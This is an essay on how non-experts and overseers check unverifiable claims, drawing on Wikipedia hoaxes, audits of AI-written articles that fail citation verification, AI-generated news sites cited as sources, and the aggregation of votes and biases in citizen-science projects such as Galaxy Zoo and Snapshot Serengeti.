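A source can also exist but be inaccessible to the editor checking it. An American university student wrote an article presenting himself as the mayor of a small Chinese town. When an editor challenged it, the student cited a paywalled source. The editor promised to look it up once he was back on campus but never did, and the hoax lasted seven years.

The Zhemao case combined several of these obstacles. Between 2019 and 2022, a Chinese Wikipedia user called Zhemao wrote 206 fake articles about medieval Russia, describing battles, princes and a silver mine, with footnotes to Russian books. She had presented herself as a scholar of the subject, but after she was exposed she admitted that she had no such training and had invented material to fill the gaps in what she could translate. A novelist looking for material exposed her. He became curious about the silver mine and asked Russian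 speakers to look up the references, and they found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. They didn't need to know medieval history to do this, but they did need to read Russian, which few editors of Chinese Wikipedia could do. The sourcing rule depends on some overseer being able to read the source, because otherwise a footnote can make a false claim look credible without helping anyone catch it.

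Translation software has since lowered that barrier, but it cannot help with circular sourcing, in which a real source repeats a false claim from Wikipedia and is then cited as evidence for it. In July 2008 a 17-year-old student added to the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, that it is also called the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up as a private joke. According to Wikipedia, it stayed in the article for six years, during which hundreds of websites, several newspapers and some books from university presses repeated it. Editors later cited one of the newspapers in support of the nickname. An overseer who checked that citation would have found a real newspaper that contained the claim.

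A layman can sometimes detect this by comparing dates. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so he can find out when the nickname first appeared there and ask for a source published earlier. If there is none, the claim is suspect. This check takes little effort, but it raises false alarms about recent events and discoveries, which Wikipedia may cover before books do. And after six years, if enough people have read that the animal is called a Brazilian aardvark and have started calling it that, the nickname has become correct.

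### The dispute over Polish Holocaust history

Some false claims, unlike the hoaxes so far, come from respectable-looking authors. For about 15 years, English Wikipedia stated that the Germans had run an extermination camp in Warsaw, where they killed some 200,000 people, mostly non-Jewish Poles, in gas chambers. There was a concentration camp in Warsaw, but historians have found no good evidence of the gas chambers. The story came from a Polish judge who had published a book about it, so an editor could cite the book accurately, with a page number. The claim stayed until 2019, when the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported on it.

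*Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), by the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein, discusses this case and many others. They examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion pages and other records of editors' work, and interviewed editors. They concluded that a small group of committed editors had for years promoted a version of history favoured by Polish nationalists. In their account, the articles exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews, played down Polish antisemitism, and overstated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis. Much of this had footnotes, but the historians often objected that the editors relied on marginal or self-published writers and kept mainstream scholarship out.

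The criticised editors denied coordinating or trying to distort anything. They replied that the essay contained factual errors, quoted them selectively, and repeated accusations from a user whom Wikipedia had banned for harassing his opponents. Some of these points concern who did what on which date, and anyone with patience can check them in Wikipedia's public records. But judging whether an article exaggerates the number of Poles who helped Jews requires knowing what the evidence is and how historians weigh it.

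The Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers elected by other editors, makes final decisions about editors' behaviour. It opened a case on the dispute on its own initiative and ruled in May 2023. It barred three editors, who had not all been on the same side, from the subject. It did not decide which version of the history was right, because its long-standing practice is to judge conduct and leave content to the editors.

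A committee of this kind can find that someone insulted his opponents, kept reversing their edits, or repeatedly cited sources for things they do not contain, which it can check by comparing two texts. Such findings help people who know the history do their work without being worn down. But a polite editor can still mislead by selection, as in the opioid documents, without any single edit breaking a rule. The committee would have to know the historical literature to see that.

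The committee had already tried to address this difficulty in 2019, when it restricted sources for articles on the subject to academic books, peer-reviewed journals and the publications of reputable institutions. The 2023 ruling kept a version of that restriction. It probably helps, because it excludes self-published work without anyone having to refute it, but it also shifts the argument to which institutions are reputable. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, for instance, is a large state body that employs professional historians, and some other historians accuse it of serving the government's view of the past.

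Klein objected after the ruling that the committee had dealt with incivility but not with the distortion of history. This seems to me a largely fair description of what it did, but it is less clear what it should have done instead. Its members were volunteers not chosen for their knowledge of wartime Poland, so their verdict on the history would have deserved little trust. They could have asked a panel of historians, but they would have had to decide which historians to ask, and the editors had been fighting over that for years.

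## AI-written articles on Wikipedia

Hoaxers and partisans have to do some work to get a false claim into Wikipedia. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce a page of encyclopedic prose with footnotes in a minute or two. Most people who paste such text into an article probably mean no harm. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, reports the most thorough check of what they add. Wiki Education brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia, most of them students who write articles as coursework.

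### The audit

In the first half of 2025, the organisation's staff noticed more and more text with the marks of a chatbot, such as bold words in odd places. Other editors could fix the style, but the staff wanted to know whether the content was accurate. They used Pangram, a tool that classifies text as human or AI-written, to check all 3,078 new articles from their programmes since 2022. It flagged 178 as AI-written, or about 6%, and none from before ChatGPT's launch. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

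Only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, had fabricated references, fewer than expected, but more than two-thirds failed verification. A typical sentence sounded plausible and cited a real source on the right subject, but the source did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. A program that only checked whether the cited works exist would have caught about 12 articles and missed more than 100 that failed verification.

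Most of the text that the staff removed had seemed acceptable on a quick reading. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the organisation's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, explains that editors have always judged a stranger's work partly by whether it is coherent and shows some familiarity with the subject. This used to be a reasonable shortcut, because someone who could write convincingly about beetles had usually read about them. Chatbots write just as smoothly when the footnotes are wrong. An AI-written passage in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French publications, and these footnotes would have looked respectable to an editor who read neither language. According to a Taiwanese news report, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), both publications existed but were irrelevant, and the French one was about a different organism.

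Failed verification does not show that a claim is false. Ross says that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail when they have to link a particular claim to a particular source. Suppose an article gives the year in which a naturalist first described a beetle, and the cited source does not mention it. The year may be correct and supported by another publication, or the model may have made it up. An editor cannot tell which from the cited source. He would have to find another source that covers the point and, if he found none, ask someone who knows beetles. Wiki Education does not report how many of the failed claims were false, so it is unclear how many true statements the staff removed along with them.

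The staff moved recent articles back to the students' private drafts, cut others down to a few lines, and proposed the worst for deletion. Other editors cancelled several of the proposed deletions, though the staff thought those articles could not be fixed.

### How often people's citations fail

The audit had no comparison group. People misuse sources too, but the staff read only the flagged articles, so nobody knows how many of the other 2,900 would have failed the same test.

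The closest thing to a baseline for Wikipedia comes from Walden and colleagues, who found that about 27% of claims in the main text of biographies were unsupported. They chose biographies because the facts tend to be straightforward, so the rate could differ for articles on science. For an earlier study, *WiCE* (2023), Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues paid online workers to compare Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cited. The pages fully supported 33% of the sentences, partly supported 55%, and did not support 12% at all. These rates understate how well Wikipedia as a whole is supported, because the team had first discarded about 84% of the sentences, mostly ones that a program judged to be fully supported. But even if every discarded sentence was fully supported, about 11% of the original sentences would have contained something that the source did not.

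Specialists do not do much better. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 statements in the medical literature with the sources they cited. They estimate that 16.9% of such statements misreport the source, including 8% that misrepresent it seriously. The rates have not improved since the 1980s.

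All these figures are rates per claim or per sentence, whereas the audit counted articles. Suppose that 8% of claims fail independently. An article with 20 cited claims then has a 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%, chance of containing at least one failure. If the staff failed an article for a single bad sentence, a failure rate of just over two-thirds would not be unusual. The same problem applies to what Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College, told a Wiki Education panel. He said he can always find some way in which his students' flagged text fails verification, but he could probably do the same with many articles that people wrote unaided. The audit's more telling result is that in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence failed, which is far above any of the human rates.

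For a proper comparison, the staff could draw 30 flagged and 30 unflagged articles at random and check ten citations in each without knowing which articles were flagged. This could take less than another month.

It would also help show what the detector misses, which is another gap in the evidence. Pangram's false alarms are fairly well understood. Researchers gave it students' edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch, without the dates, and it classified all of them as human. It did raise false alarms later on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose. But nobody has a similar collection of recent student work in which they know for certain what AI wrote, and Wiki Education concedes in its mid-2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), that it has no good way to assess what Pangram misses. (Pangram's makers donate the service, which gives Wiki Education some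 reason to think well of it.) The detector cut the reading from 3,078 articles to 178. This is very useful if the unflagged articles are much sounder than the flagged ones, but the audit did not test whether they are.

### Asking the contributor for the passage

Since the second half of 2025, the organisation has run its participants' edits through Pangram almost as soon as they are made. It treats a flag only as a reason to check the sources, not as proof that AI wrote the text. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant who added it to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises. If the participant can do this, the text is acceptable, whether a person or AI wrote it. Otherwise, staff ask the participant not to restore it.

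This saves the checker a good deal of work. Instead of searching a long paper for something that may not be there, he compares two short passages and can confirm that the quotation is genuine by searching the source for its exact words. A student who has read the source can find the paragraph in minutes, but one who hasn't must read it first. Somebody still has to open the source, because a student who asked a chatbot for the article can also ask it for the quotations. In late 2025 the organisation also relied on expertise at this stage, letting disputed text return if the course instructor, who knew the subject, vouched for its accuracy and could find the facts in the cited sources. Many instructors who tried this concluded that the chatbots' text was not verifiable.

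The results look good, with some reservations. Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors in autumn 2025, and 217 of them (3%) had more than one alert. Of the 1,406 alerts in the second half of the year, 314 concerned live articles. Most came from early exercises and drafts. About 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article, whereas Wiki Education had expected about 25% to add AI text to articles if the earlier trend continued. In the first half of 2026, Pangram flagged just over 10% of the content that students added, down from a peak in spring 2025. The 10% includes drafts, while the 5% covers only live articles, so the two figures do not show that the problem doubled after the autumn.

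The cause of the fall is less clear. The 25% was an extrapolation, and no similar group of students went without the warnings. Students who are emailed each time a detector flags their text may stop using chatbots, or they may learn to disguise the text with programs sold for that purpose. Either response would reduce the number of flags, but only the first would improve the articles. Wiki Education plans a new exercise in which students try to verify flagged text that earlier participants added. The exercise could supply the comparison that the audit lacked if it also included some unflagged text and the results were kept.

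### The 2026 ban and its enforcement

On 24 November 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted their first general guideline on AI-written articles. It was only a few sentences long and told editors not to use language models to write new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026 they replaced it with a much broader one, by a vote of 40 to 2 according to Information Age, which cites 404 Media. The new guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with a few exceptions, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may still ask a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, and may use one to translate articles from other languages under further rules. The guideline advises caution even with corrections, because a model can change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports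 it.

German Wikipedia had gone further a month earlier. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the encyclopedia's editors voted 208 to 108 to ban text that language models had created or edited, in discussions as well as articles. Translation and research tools are exempt there too.

These bans concern how someone produced a text, which other editors usually cannot observe. A few contributors reveal that they used a chatbot by leaving in its offer to rewrite the passage. Otherwise editors have to judge by style, and Alex Lum, an Australian administrator, told Information Age that people cite long dashes as a sign of AI although Wikipedia's own style uses them. The English guideline therefore requires more than stylistic evidence before anyone is punished, and recommends checking whether the text complies with the core content policies and looking at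 the editor's other recent edits. In practice, editors often still have to open the sources. The ban does give newcomers a clear instruction, which helps because many do not know that a chatbot's footnotes are unreliable, and it gives editors a reason to refuse a text without first proving it wrong.

One objection to the ban is that it also excludes accurate text from people who use AI carefully. Wiki Education answers this well for the chatbots its staff dealt with. Verifying an AI-written article took far longer than researching and writing one would have, so a careful user would have saved no time. But this answer depends on how often the citations fail, and the audited articles date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Jimmy Wales as saying in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem remains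 "very, very bad". Ross and Wunsch were still describing the same failures in September. Neither they nor Wales gave a new count, so it is hard to say how much the failure rate has fallen.

Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup have been tracking down AI-written text since 2023. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) and 林 both report an October 2026 interview with Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the project who also proposed the March guideline. Lebleu said that volunteers still look for stock phrases but now also examine editing histories and check whether citations support the claims. They find, among other faults, real sources whose contents the AI misdescribed. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, though Lebleu says it makes mistakes too.

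The project's guide recommends checking the citation for a suspicious sentence, then going through the same contributor's other recent additions. Editors found all of Halavais's planted errors this way, and the method should work even better on AI text, because someone who pastes in one chatbot answer has often pasted in others. Administrators can delete an article quickly if it has unmistakable signs of machine generation, but a high detector score does not count as one of these signs.

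### Checking takes longer than writing

Wiki Education estimates that its clean-up took far more time than the students had spent on the articles, but it does not say how many hours. If ten people had worked on it full-time for 20 days, they would have spent more than one working day on each of the 178 articles. A chatbot could have drafted some of those articles in less time than a reviewer would need to read the first source. At more than a day per article, five such students could occupy a reviewer for a working week with one afternoon's work.

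The imbalance is worse when no person is involved in the writing. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an AI agent can work around the clock and cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one using a language model. Ross adds that AI makes promotion easier because advertisers no longer need to learn Wikipedia's neutral tone. Even people who want to help can make more work for others. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites research by Zhou and colleagues, who found that language models make complex Wikipedia tasks easier to attempt but leave editors to evaluate and verify the results.

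Editors have responded partly by making articles easier to reject. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that if people can generate bogus content quickly, others must be able to delete it just as quickly. In a dispute over paid translators, editors also tried judging contributors by a sample of their work.

The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit organisation, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, one of the association's job advertisements offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour at full time, and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. Editors noticed that some translations contained claims or sources that did not belong there. A draft about the La Bourdonnayes,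 a French noble family, cited a specific book page for the family's origins, but Lebleu checked the page and found no mention of them. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs that cited material on an unrelated subject. To avoid picking only bad cases, Lebleu also checked the first few translations on a list, and found errors there too.

The editors chose to restrict the translators rather than ban them. A translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked without further warning if anyone finds another example. Editors may then delete all of that translator's additions without checking them, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for them.

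Under this rule, editors can stop a careless and prolific translator by checking only a few of his articles. Someone who publishes ten articles a week will produce about 260 in six months. If editors check one in 20, they will read 13. If half of his articles contain a failure, they can expect to find six or seven, which is enough for a block. If only a tenth do, they will probably find one or two, and he can carry on, leaving about two dozen faulty articles undetected. The rule also doesn't adjust for how much someone has written, so if editors checked all 260 articles by a very careful translator, he could reach five failures with an error rate of only 2%.

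Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's president, accepts that errors occur but would prefer the same standard for everyone. He denies that translators have a quota and says they must check their work against the cited sources. They must now also run each draft through a second language model, which looks for differences from the original. He calls the early findings highly effective but gives no figures. The second model could catch a paragraph that the first one added, unless both make the same mistake. It cannot catch a bad citation already in the original, because a faithful translation will reproduce it.

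### Contaminated sources

All these checks depend on the source being worth citing. A chatbot can also write the source, and an article may then cite it accurately. Suppose an AI-written news site reports that a town's mayor has resigned, and a Wikipedia editor adds this with a link. Anyone who opens the link will find a page that looks like a newspaper and contains the claim, so quoting the passage would not help.

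The French news outlet Next keeps a list of French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated text. The list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 by November 2026, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article Next wrote with Wikimédia France, an association that supports Wikipedia. The sites copy the look and vocabulary of the press to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. By April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population was visiting at least one of the 250 most popular sites, so Wikipedia editors are likely to come across them when searching for sources.

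Wikipedia editors have often cited AI-generated news sites. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), from a French monitoring service for scientific information, reports that a comparison of a list of these sites with French Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, or about 14 per site.

This does not mean that 30,000 claims are false. Next objects that probably nobody has reviewed what these sites publish, so they may repeat things a model invented. A site may also have taken its facts from Wikipedia, which would make citing it circular, as with the Brazilian aardvark. Comparing dates can expose some circular citations, but not cases where the site and the Wikipedia article both repeat an error from the same chatbot.

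A layman can do little about this by reading one page at a time, but he can look the site up on a list. He then doesn't have to judge the source himself, because Next's journalists have already judged it by eye. They seem to do this well. In 2025 they gave Wikipedia's editors a list of just over 800 such sites cited in its articles, and the editors checked it and found no false alarms. If that check was thorough, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 0.4%, though that could still mean several dozen legitimate sites on a list of 20,000. Nobody knows how many AI-written sites are missing from the list, and dozens of new reports arrive every week.

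Removing the existing references is slow because someone has to find a better source for each claim or decide to delete it. Volunteers are spending December 2026 on 31 of the sites, one a day, and at that pace all 2,187 would take about six years. Next and Wikimédia France also plan to block new references to the listed sites, which takes almost no work because a program can do it.

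## Volunteers who classify the same image many times

Wikipedia's sourcing rule works only when there is a source to check. There is none for the label on a blurred night photograph of an antelope, and an ecologist with a million such photographs cannot look at them all. Many citizen science projects, which recruit the public to help with research, show each image to several untrained people and compare their answers. The ecologist overseeing the work then has to judge labels for images that no expert has seen, mostly by how much the volunteers agreed.

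### From votes to data

Galaxy Zoo, which began in July 2007, asked volunteers to classify images of galaxies by pressing one of six buttons, including one for elliptical galaxies and one each for spirals that wind clockwise and anticlockwise. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, report that by late November 85,276 people had cast over 36 million votes on 893,212 galaxies. After the team removed repeat votes by the same person, about 39 votes per galaxy remained. A galaxy entered the "clean" sample if at least ten people had voted on it and more than 80% of them had chosen the same class. Only about a third of the galaxies qualified, even when the team counted all the spiral buttons as one class.

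Snapshot Serengeti applies the same idea to wildlife. By 2013, its 225 motion-triggered cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park had taken 1.2 million bursts of one to three photographs. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015) explain how volunteers classified them in *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*. Each volunteer chooses from 48 species and groups, or presses "nothing here". Volunteers don't have to pass a test, but beginners can narrow the list by horn shape, colour or pattern. There is no "don't know" button, because people overused it in an early trial. The project stops showing a burst when the first five people see nothing, when ten people in all see nothing, when ten name the same species, or when 25 have named any species. The species with the most votes becomes the label.

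The project measures disagreement with a score called evenness, −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* / ln *S*, where *pᵢ* is the share of votes for species *i* and *S* is the number of species that anyone named. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split equally. In one sample burst, ten of 14 people correctly named a spotted hyena, two chose warthog, one jackal and one wildcat, which gives an evenness of 0.65. In a harder burst, impala, Grant's gazelle and dik-dik received five votes each and the rest were scattered, which gives an evenness of about 0.95. The project's label, impala, was correct, but the votes did not favor it over the other two species.

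### How often the volunteers were right

*A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) compared the volunteers' combined labels with experts' answers for 3,829 randomly chosen images. The labels matched in 97.9% of cases. Single volunteers were right about 85% of the time. Single experts matched the experts' agreed answers 96.6% of the time, because experts also get tired and click on the wrong animal. Five volunteers per image would have given about 90% accuracy, and ten about 95%. More than a third of the volunteers' errors were on 29 images in which the experts could not identify the animal either.

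The average overstates accuracy on the harder species because more than half of the images show wildebeest or zebra, which are easy to identify. Labels of giraffe and hippopotamus were always right, but labels of jackal were right 70% of the time and labels of aardwolf, a small insect-eating relative of the hyenas, only 50%. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy stayed low even with 30 volunteers per image.

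Labels for rare species are less reliable partly because there are so many common animals to mistake for them. The volunteers labeled 5,303 image bursts as spotted hyenas and 115 as striped hyenas. If 1% of the spotted hyenas were misidentified as striped, about 53 of those 115 records would be false, which would ruin a study of striped hyenas but hardly affect a count of spotted ones.

Disagreement predicted error very well. Labels with an evenness below 0.5 were right 99.8% of the time, compared with 85% above 0.5 and 71% above 0.75. These rates come from an expanded sample of 5,558 images with extra rare species. They imply that about 1,800 images scored above 0.5, and that about 270 of those were wrong or unidentifiable. The other 3,700 or so contained fewer than ten errors. An expert who checked only the third of images above 0.5 would therefore find nearly all the mistakes, along with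 five or six correct labels for each one. The hyena that ten of 14 people recognised would be one of these false alarms.

Anyone can compute evenness without being able to identify the animals, but experts were needed to show that 0.5 was a useful threshold. Five researchers labelled the original reference sample, which covered about 1.3% of the bursts with animals. Swanson and colleagues recommend that every project make its own reference sample, because accuracy depends on the species, the website and the volunteers. Experts also drew up the list of species. One burst in the sample showed a duiker, a small antelope missing from the list, so no number of volunteers could have labelled it correctly.

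### What more votes can correct

Suppose five volunteers each identify an animal correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. The chance that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41.0%, and the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%. Adding these, the majority is right about 94% of the time. With 25 volunteers, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

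Now suppose that one image in ten is misleading, perhaps because grass hides the animal's tail. Each volunteer has a 35% chance of identifying such an image correctly, and everyone who gets it wrong names the same other species. On the remaining images each volunteer is right 85% of the time, so the average is still 80%. But five volunteers now produce a correct majority only 90% of the time, and 25 volunteers raise this only to about 91%. The larger group is almost always right about the ordinary images. On the misleading ones, the chance of a correct majority falls from 24% with five volunteers to 6% with 25, because most volunteers tend to choose the wrong species and adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

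This is correlated error, and measuring disagreement catches only some of it. In the example, the votes on a misleading image would split about 65 to 35, which would alert a careful overseer. If the hidden tail fooled 98% of people, the vote would be nearly unanimous, so nobody would think to check.

Volunteers often make the same mistake as one another. In the 2015 sample, their combined votes mislabelled 12 of 67 Grant's gazelles, nearly always as the much more common Thomson's gazelle. Majority voting also works poorly when people miss things more often than they report things that aren't there. Marine iguanas, for example, are hard to see against dark rock. *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images* found that the most reliable rule was to accept that a picture contained iguanas if at least five of 20 or 30 volunteers said it did. The researchers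 needed experts' answers to find this rule.

### The galaxies in the mirror

Galaxy Zoo had an unusually clear case of shared bias. Its clean sample contained 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones. If both kinds were equally common, chance would almost never produce a difference this large (more than seven standard deviations). A real excess would have been a remarkable discovery, because cosmologists assume that the universe has no preferred direction.

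Land and colleagues had reason to doubt the excess, which was about the same at every distance. A physical cause would probably have had more effect at some distances than at others. Volunteers in general also pressed the anticlockwise button more often, so a few careless or malicious people could not have caused the excess. More votes of the same kind would only have made it look more certain.

The team therefore put new versions of 91,303 galaxy images on the website, some mirrored and some only changed to black and white. A mirror turns every clockwise spiral into an anticlockwise one, so a real excess of anticlockwise galaxies should appear as a clockwise excess in the mirrored images. In an effectively random subset, 923 anticlockwise and 839 clockwise galaxies passed the clean standard in black and white. In the mirrored images, volunteers still reported more anticlockwise galaxies,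 by 905 to 864. Among galaxies that passed in both versions, there were 739 of each.

The fault therefore lay in how people labelled the images. Perhaps people see anticlockwise patterns more easily, or perhaps the website's design nudged them towards the anticlockwise button. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations. It also did not prove that the two kinds are equally common, but it showed that any real excess was at most about 2%, roughly half of what the volunteers had reported.

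The test needed no expert labels of which way each galaxy turned, because mirroring an image reverses the direction, whatever it is. But a scientist had to suspect the bias and think of a change to the images that would expose it. The team also had to recognize the need for the black-and-white copies. Volunteers' habits changed measurably from month to month, especially after a newsletter brought a surge of visitors, so new votes on mirrored images could not be fairly compared with old votes on the originals.

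The same test would miss a bias that affects original and mirrored images equally. If volunteers mistook faint spirals for elliptical galaxies, they would make the same mistake with the mirrored images, and someone would have to think of another test. Overseers can also use this method on AI. If an AI system prefers the first of two essays, and prefers the other one when someone swaps their order, it is responding to the order rather than the quality.

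Oddly, the labels for individual galaxies were almost all correct. Land and colleagues point out that some 35 strangers would have to press the same wrong button to mislabel a clean galaxy. They also compared their labels with those of Longo, who had classified about 2,800 galaxies by eye and reported a preferred direction. Both gave a direction for 2,388 of the galaxies and disagreed on only ten. When the team re-examined those ten, it decided that Longo had been wrong each time.

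The bias entered the sample through the 80% standard. If 82% of voters recognise an anticlockwise galaxy but only 79% recognise an equally clear clockwise one, only the first enters the sample. The totals can then be wrong even if every label in the sample is right, so checking labels one at a time, even with an expert, would not reveal the bias. Some camera-trap studies run a similar risk. *Multi‐Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use*, a study in Kenya, accepted a species only if at least 66% of volunteers had named it, and discarded images with a lot of disagreement unless an expert had labelled them. These rules remove many errors, but they probably also remove a larger share of the images of species that people find confusing.

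To correct the totals, Land and colleagues lowered the standard for clockwise galaxies to 78%. Longo objected in *Evidence for a Preferred Handedness of Spiral Galaxies* (2009) that the correction assumes the same bias for all galaxies, although the direction is much easier to see in large, bright ones. Land and colleagues had already called their correction crude for much the same reason and warned against comparing the two totals within any part of the corrected sample.

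### Training, hidden tests and pay

Volunteers seem to improve with practice. Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing data quality in citizen science*, report that newcomers to Snapshot Serengeti were 78.5% accurate on average, while most people who had classified hundreds of images were over 90% accurate. Some of this difference may arise because people who are bad at the task give up sooner. But training can help a good deal. In Gravity Spy, volunteers label bursts of noise in data from a gravitational-wave observatory, and an AI model gives each volunteer harder types as their skill grows. According to the innovation foundation Nesta, this raised accuracy from 54% to 90%.

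*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science* (Fortson, Crowston and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which novice birdwatchers learned less about birds when they used an AI assistant. This could matter for projects that let AI handle the easy images, since beginners may need those for practice.

Organisers can also measure volunteers' skill by mixing in test items whose answers they already know, without revealing which items are tests. Stardust@home, whose volunteers search for grains of interstellar dust, does this and tells people how well they are doing. Planet Hunters, which looks for planets around other stars, inserts artificial signals. No expert has to label these signals, because the organisers know where they put them. But the organisers must know what a real planet's signal looks like, or the test won't measure how well volunteers find real planets.

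Hidden tests can reveal a bias that every volunteer shares, whereas checking whether volunteers agree cannot. The tests must include the kind of image that misleads volunteers, and they need a fairly large number of items, because a volunteer who is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

Projects can give more weight to volunteers who seem reliable. Kosmala and colleagues cite a study in which weighting people by how often they agreed with others raised the accuracy of Snapshot Serengeti's labels from 96.4% to 98.6%. Galaxy Zoo tried a similar weighting and found that it made little difference. Weighting by agreement can penalise a volunteer who is more careful than the rest, because it treats the majority's answer as correct.

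All these methods work better when people are trying to get the answer right. In *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science*, Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues compared how well 835 volunteers and 156 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk spotted signs of wetland loss or restoration in aerial photographs of the Louisiana coast. The majority answer matched the experts' on 89.6% of images for the volunteers and 70.4% for the paid workers. Answering "no" every time would have scored 67.1%, so the paid workers added very little. The volunteers cast many more votes per image, but they still scored 86.5% when the number of votes per image was made equal.

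When at least 90% of the volunteers agreed, they matched the experts every time, and when only 50–60% agreed, they matched them 61% of the time. The paid workers seldom agreed strongly, and their agreement was not a reliable sign of accuracy, probably because many were clicking without looking. Raising the number of votes from three to ten made little difference for the images that divided the volunteers most, as one would expect if something in those images was misleading people.

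This does not show that pay makes people careless. Workers each received $1.30 regardless of how many images they labelled or how well, so they lost nothing by clicking at random. Gandhi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with simpler tasks in which workers paid by the hour did about as well as volunteers. Their own comparison used data that an environmental group had gathered for other purposes, so the two groups differed in more than pay.

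### Volunteers and AI on the same photographs

According to *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a 2026 review, AI had become about as accurate as volunteers on large sets of camera-trap images by 2018 or 2019. It is often less accurate on images from places not covered in its training data. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) mentions a model trained on American images whose accuracy fell to 81.8% on Canadian images of the same species.

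In *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data*, Sharpe, Hill and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and AI could make up for each other's weaknesses, using 4,849 photo sequences from a British project. Registered volunteers' combined votes were right 97% of the time, and an AI model that had not seen these sites was right 78% of the time. Anonymous visitors also classified images on touch screens at a museum in Newcastle, but their votes were right only 71% of the time, even when combined.

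But when the visitors and the AI agreed, they were right 98% of the time. Museum visitors and a neural network tend to make different mistakes, so they seldom choose the same wrong animal. They agreed on only 1,713 sequences, though, and these were probably the easier ones. Sharpe and colleagues suggest sending the other 65% to registered volunteers for labelling, so escalation in this case would mostly be to experienced amateurs rather than professionals.

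The AI improved accuracy less when volunteers were already accurate. The first registered volunteer to see a sequence was right 95% of the time. Accepting only the three-quarters of sequences on which the AI agreed with that volunteer raised accuracy to 96%.

The Serengeti project now also combines AI with volunteers. In *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications*, Huebner, Palmer and Packer (2024) had an AI model label each photograph before volunteers classified it. If the model identified a wildebeest with fairly high confidence and the first five volunteers agreed, the label stood. Most other species needed more votes, and photographs without a majority after 15 votes went to the researchers. This halved classification time.

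Measured against experts' labels, the AI alone had an error rate of 34.89%, while the AI and volunteers together had an error rate of 8.73%. Both rates are higher than they would be for typical photographs, because the researchers deliberately included every available record of the rare species. Volunteers helped greatly with caracals, for example. The AI alone misidentified 82.76% of them, mostly as lions, but with volunteers the figure fell to 3.45%, because people readily notice a caracal's ears and tail.

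For two of the 44 species, volunteers made the results worse. The error rate for aardwolves rose from 37.19% to 44.63% because so many people mistook them for striped hyenas. The two species look alike, and photographs taken at night often don't show the tail. Huebner and colleagues suspect that volunteers were also eager to see a striped hyena. The percentages are consistent with 121 aardwolf photographs, which would make the rise nine extra errors, and it could be partly chance.

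The other species was Thomson's gazelle, whose error rate rose from 7.24% to 9.5% as volunteers confused it with Grant's gazelle and impala. Huebner and colleagues cannot explain the rise, since the project's guides describe how to tell the three apart. It is also surprising because the volunteers' combined votes were correct for 197 of 199 Thomson's gazelles in the 2015 sample. The researchers advise checking species that people are known to confuse, even when the volunteers agree. An overseer can follow this advice only if someone has already identified those species.

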